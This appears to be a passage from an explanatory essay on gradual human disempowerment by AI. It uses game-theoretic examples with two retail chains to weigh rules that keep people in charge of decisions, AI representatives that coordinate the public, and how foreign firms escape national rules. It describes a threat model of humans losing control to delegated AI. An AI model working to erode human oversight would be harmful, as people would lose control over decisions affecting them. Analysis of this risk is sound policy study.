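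If the owners prefer to delegate decisions to AI, honest advisers would tell them to do so and to oppose any limits. The owners would stay in control, as the optimists expect, but workers and shoppers would bear the harm and would need their own representatives.

Jan Kulveit, lead author on the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, has argued that giving everyone a loyal AI representative would help but would not be enough. These representatives would struggle to act together, and they would face companies and states that could afford to run better AI systems. When someone sues a large company today, even its most expensive lawyers have only human brains. In future, that person's cheap AI model might face one running on far more computing power. Kulveit therefore thinks people also need institutions, something like a state, designed to keep power in citizens' hands.

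The public might find it hard to organise. Suppose one unit in the model is worth £1 million. When both chains delegate, each gains £1 million and outsiders lose £8 million in total. If there are 400,000 outsiders, each loses £20. A chain would pay up to £1 million to block a rule, but few shoppers would give up an evening to save £20. A loyal AI representative could read the draft rule and write to the legislature for a few pence. Yet it might advise its user not to spend even that, because one more letter would hardly change the result.

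Representatives could get round this with a conditional pledge. Each might offer 50p if 200,000 others do the same, which would raise £100,000 for a campaign. The two chains could still outspend them but not outvote them. Kulveit's objection is therefore strongest where money or computing power decides the outcome, and weaker where people can vote on a clear proposal. It is also weaker if the harm is large and easy to see, since voters need less help to notice it.

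### Firms outside the rule

A country's rules may not bind all of its firms' competitors. Suppose Birch is based abroad and only Alder faces the penalty of 3. In the prisoner's dilemma, Birch delegates and gets 2. Alder keeps people in charge and gets −5, because it would get −6 if it delegated. Without the rule, both would delegate and get −3. The rule therefore leaves Alder 2 worse off and Birch 5 better off, so Alder will probably lobby for its repeal. Zvi expects such pressure between countries to be extreme, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas have a similar worry about a country that taxes automation when others don't.

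A government can reduce the problem by regulating what happens in its market, wherever the firm is based. The EU's AI Act does this. It can apply to an American or British company that uses AI to assess job candidates in the EU, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. Enforcement is harder when the evidence is abroad. A European inspector can ask a foreign retailer who approved its prices, but may have no way to check the answer. A limit on how often prices change would be easier to enforce, because anyone in Europe could watch the retailer's website.

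How exposed a firm is to foreign competition also depends on what it sells. A foreign website can undercut Alder on drills, but not easily on bags of cement. Share trading could move to another country much faster than sales of either.

In a stag hunt, a rule that binds only Alder can keep people in charge at both chains. Once Birch knows that the penalty will stop Alder from delegating, it does better to hold back too, because it would get −1 by delegating alone, while both chains get 0 if neither delegates. In a larger market with a tipping point of one third, a rule that reliably bound slightly more than two-thirds of the firms would lead the others to keep human control voluntarily. In a prisoner's dilemma, the firms outside the rule would keep delegating, however few they were.
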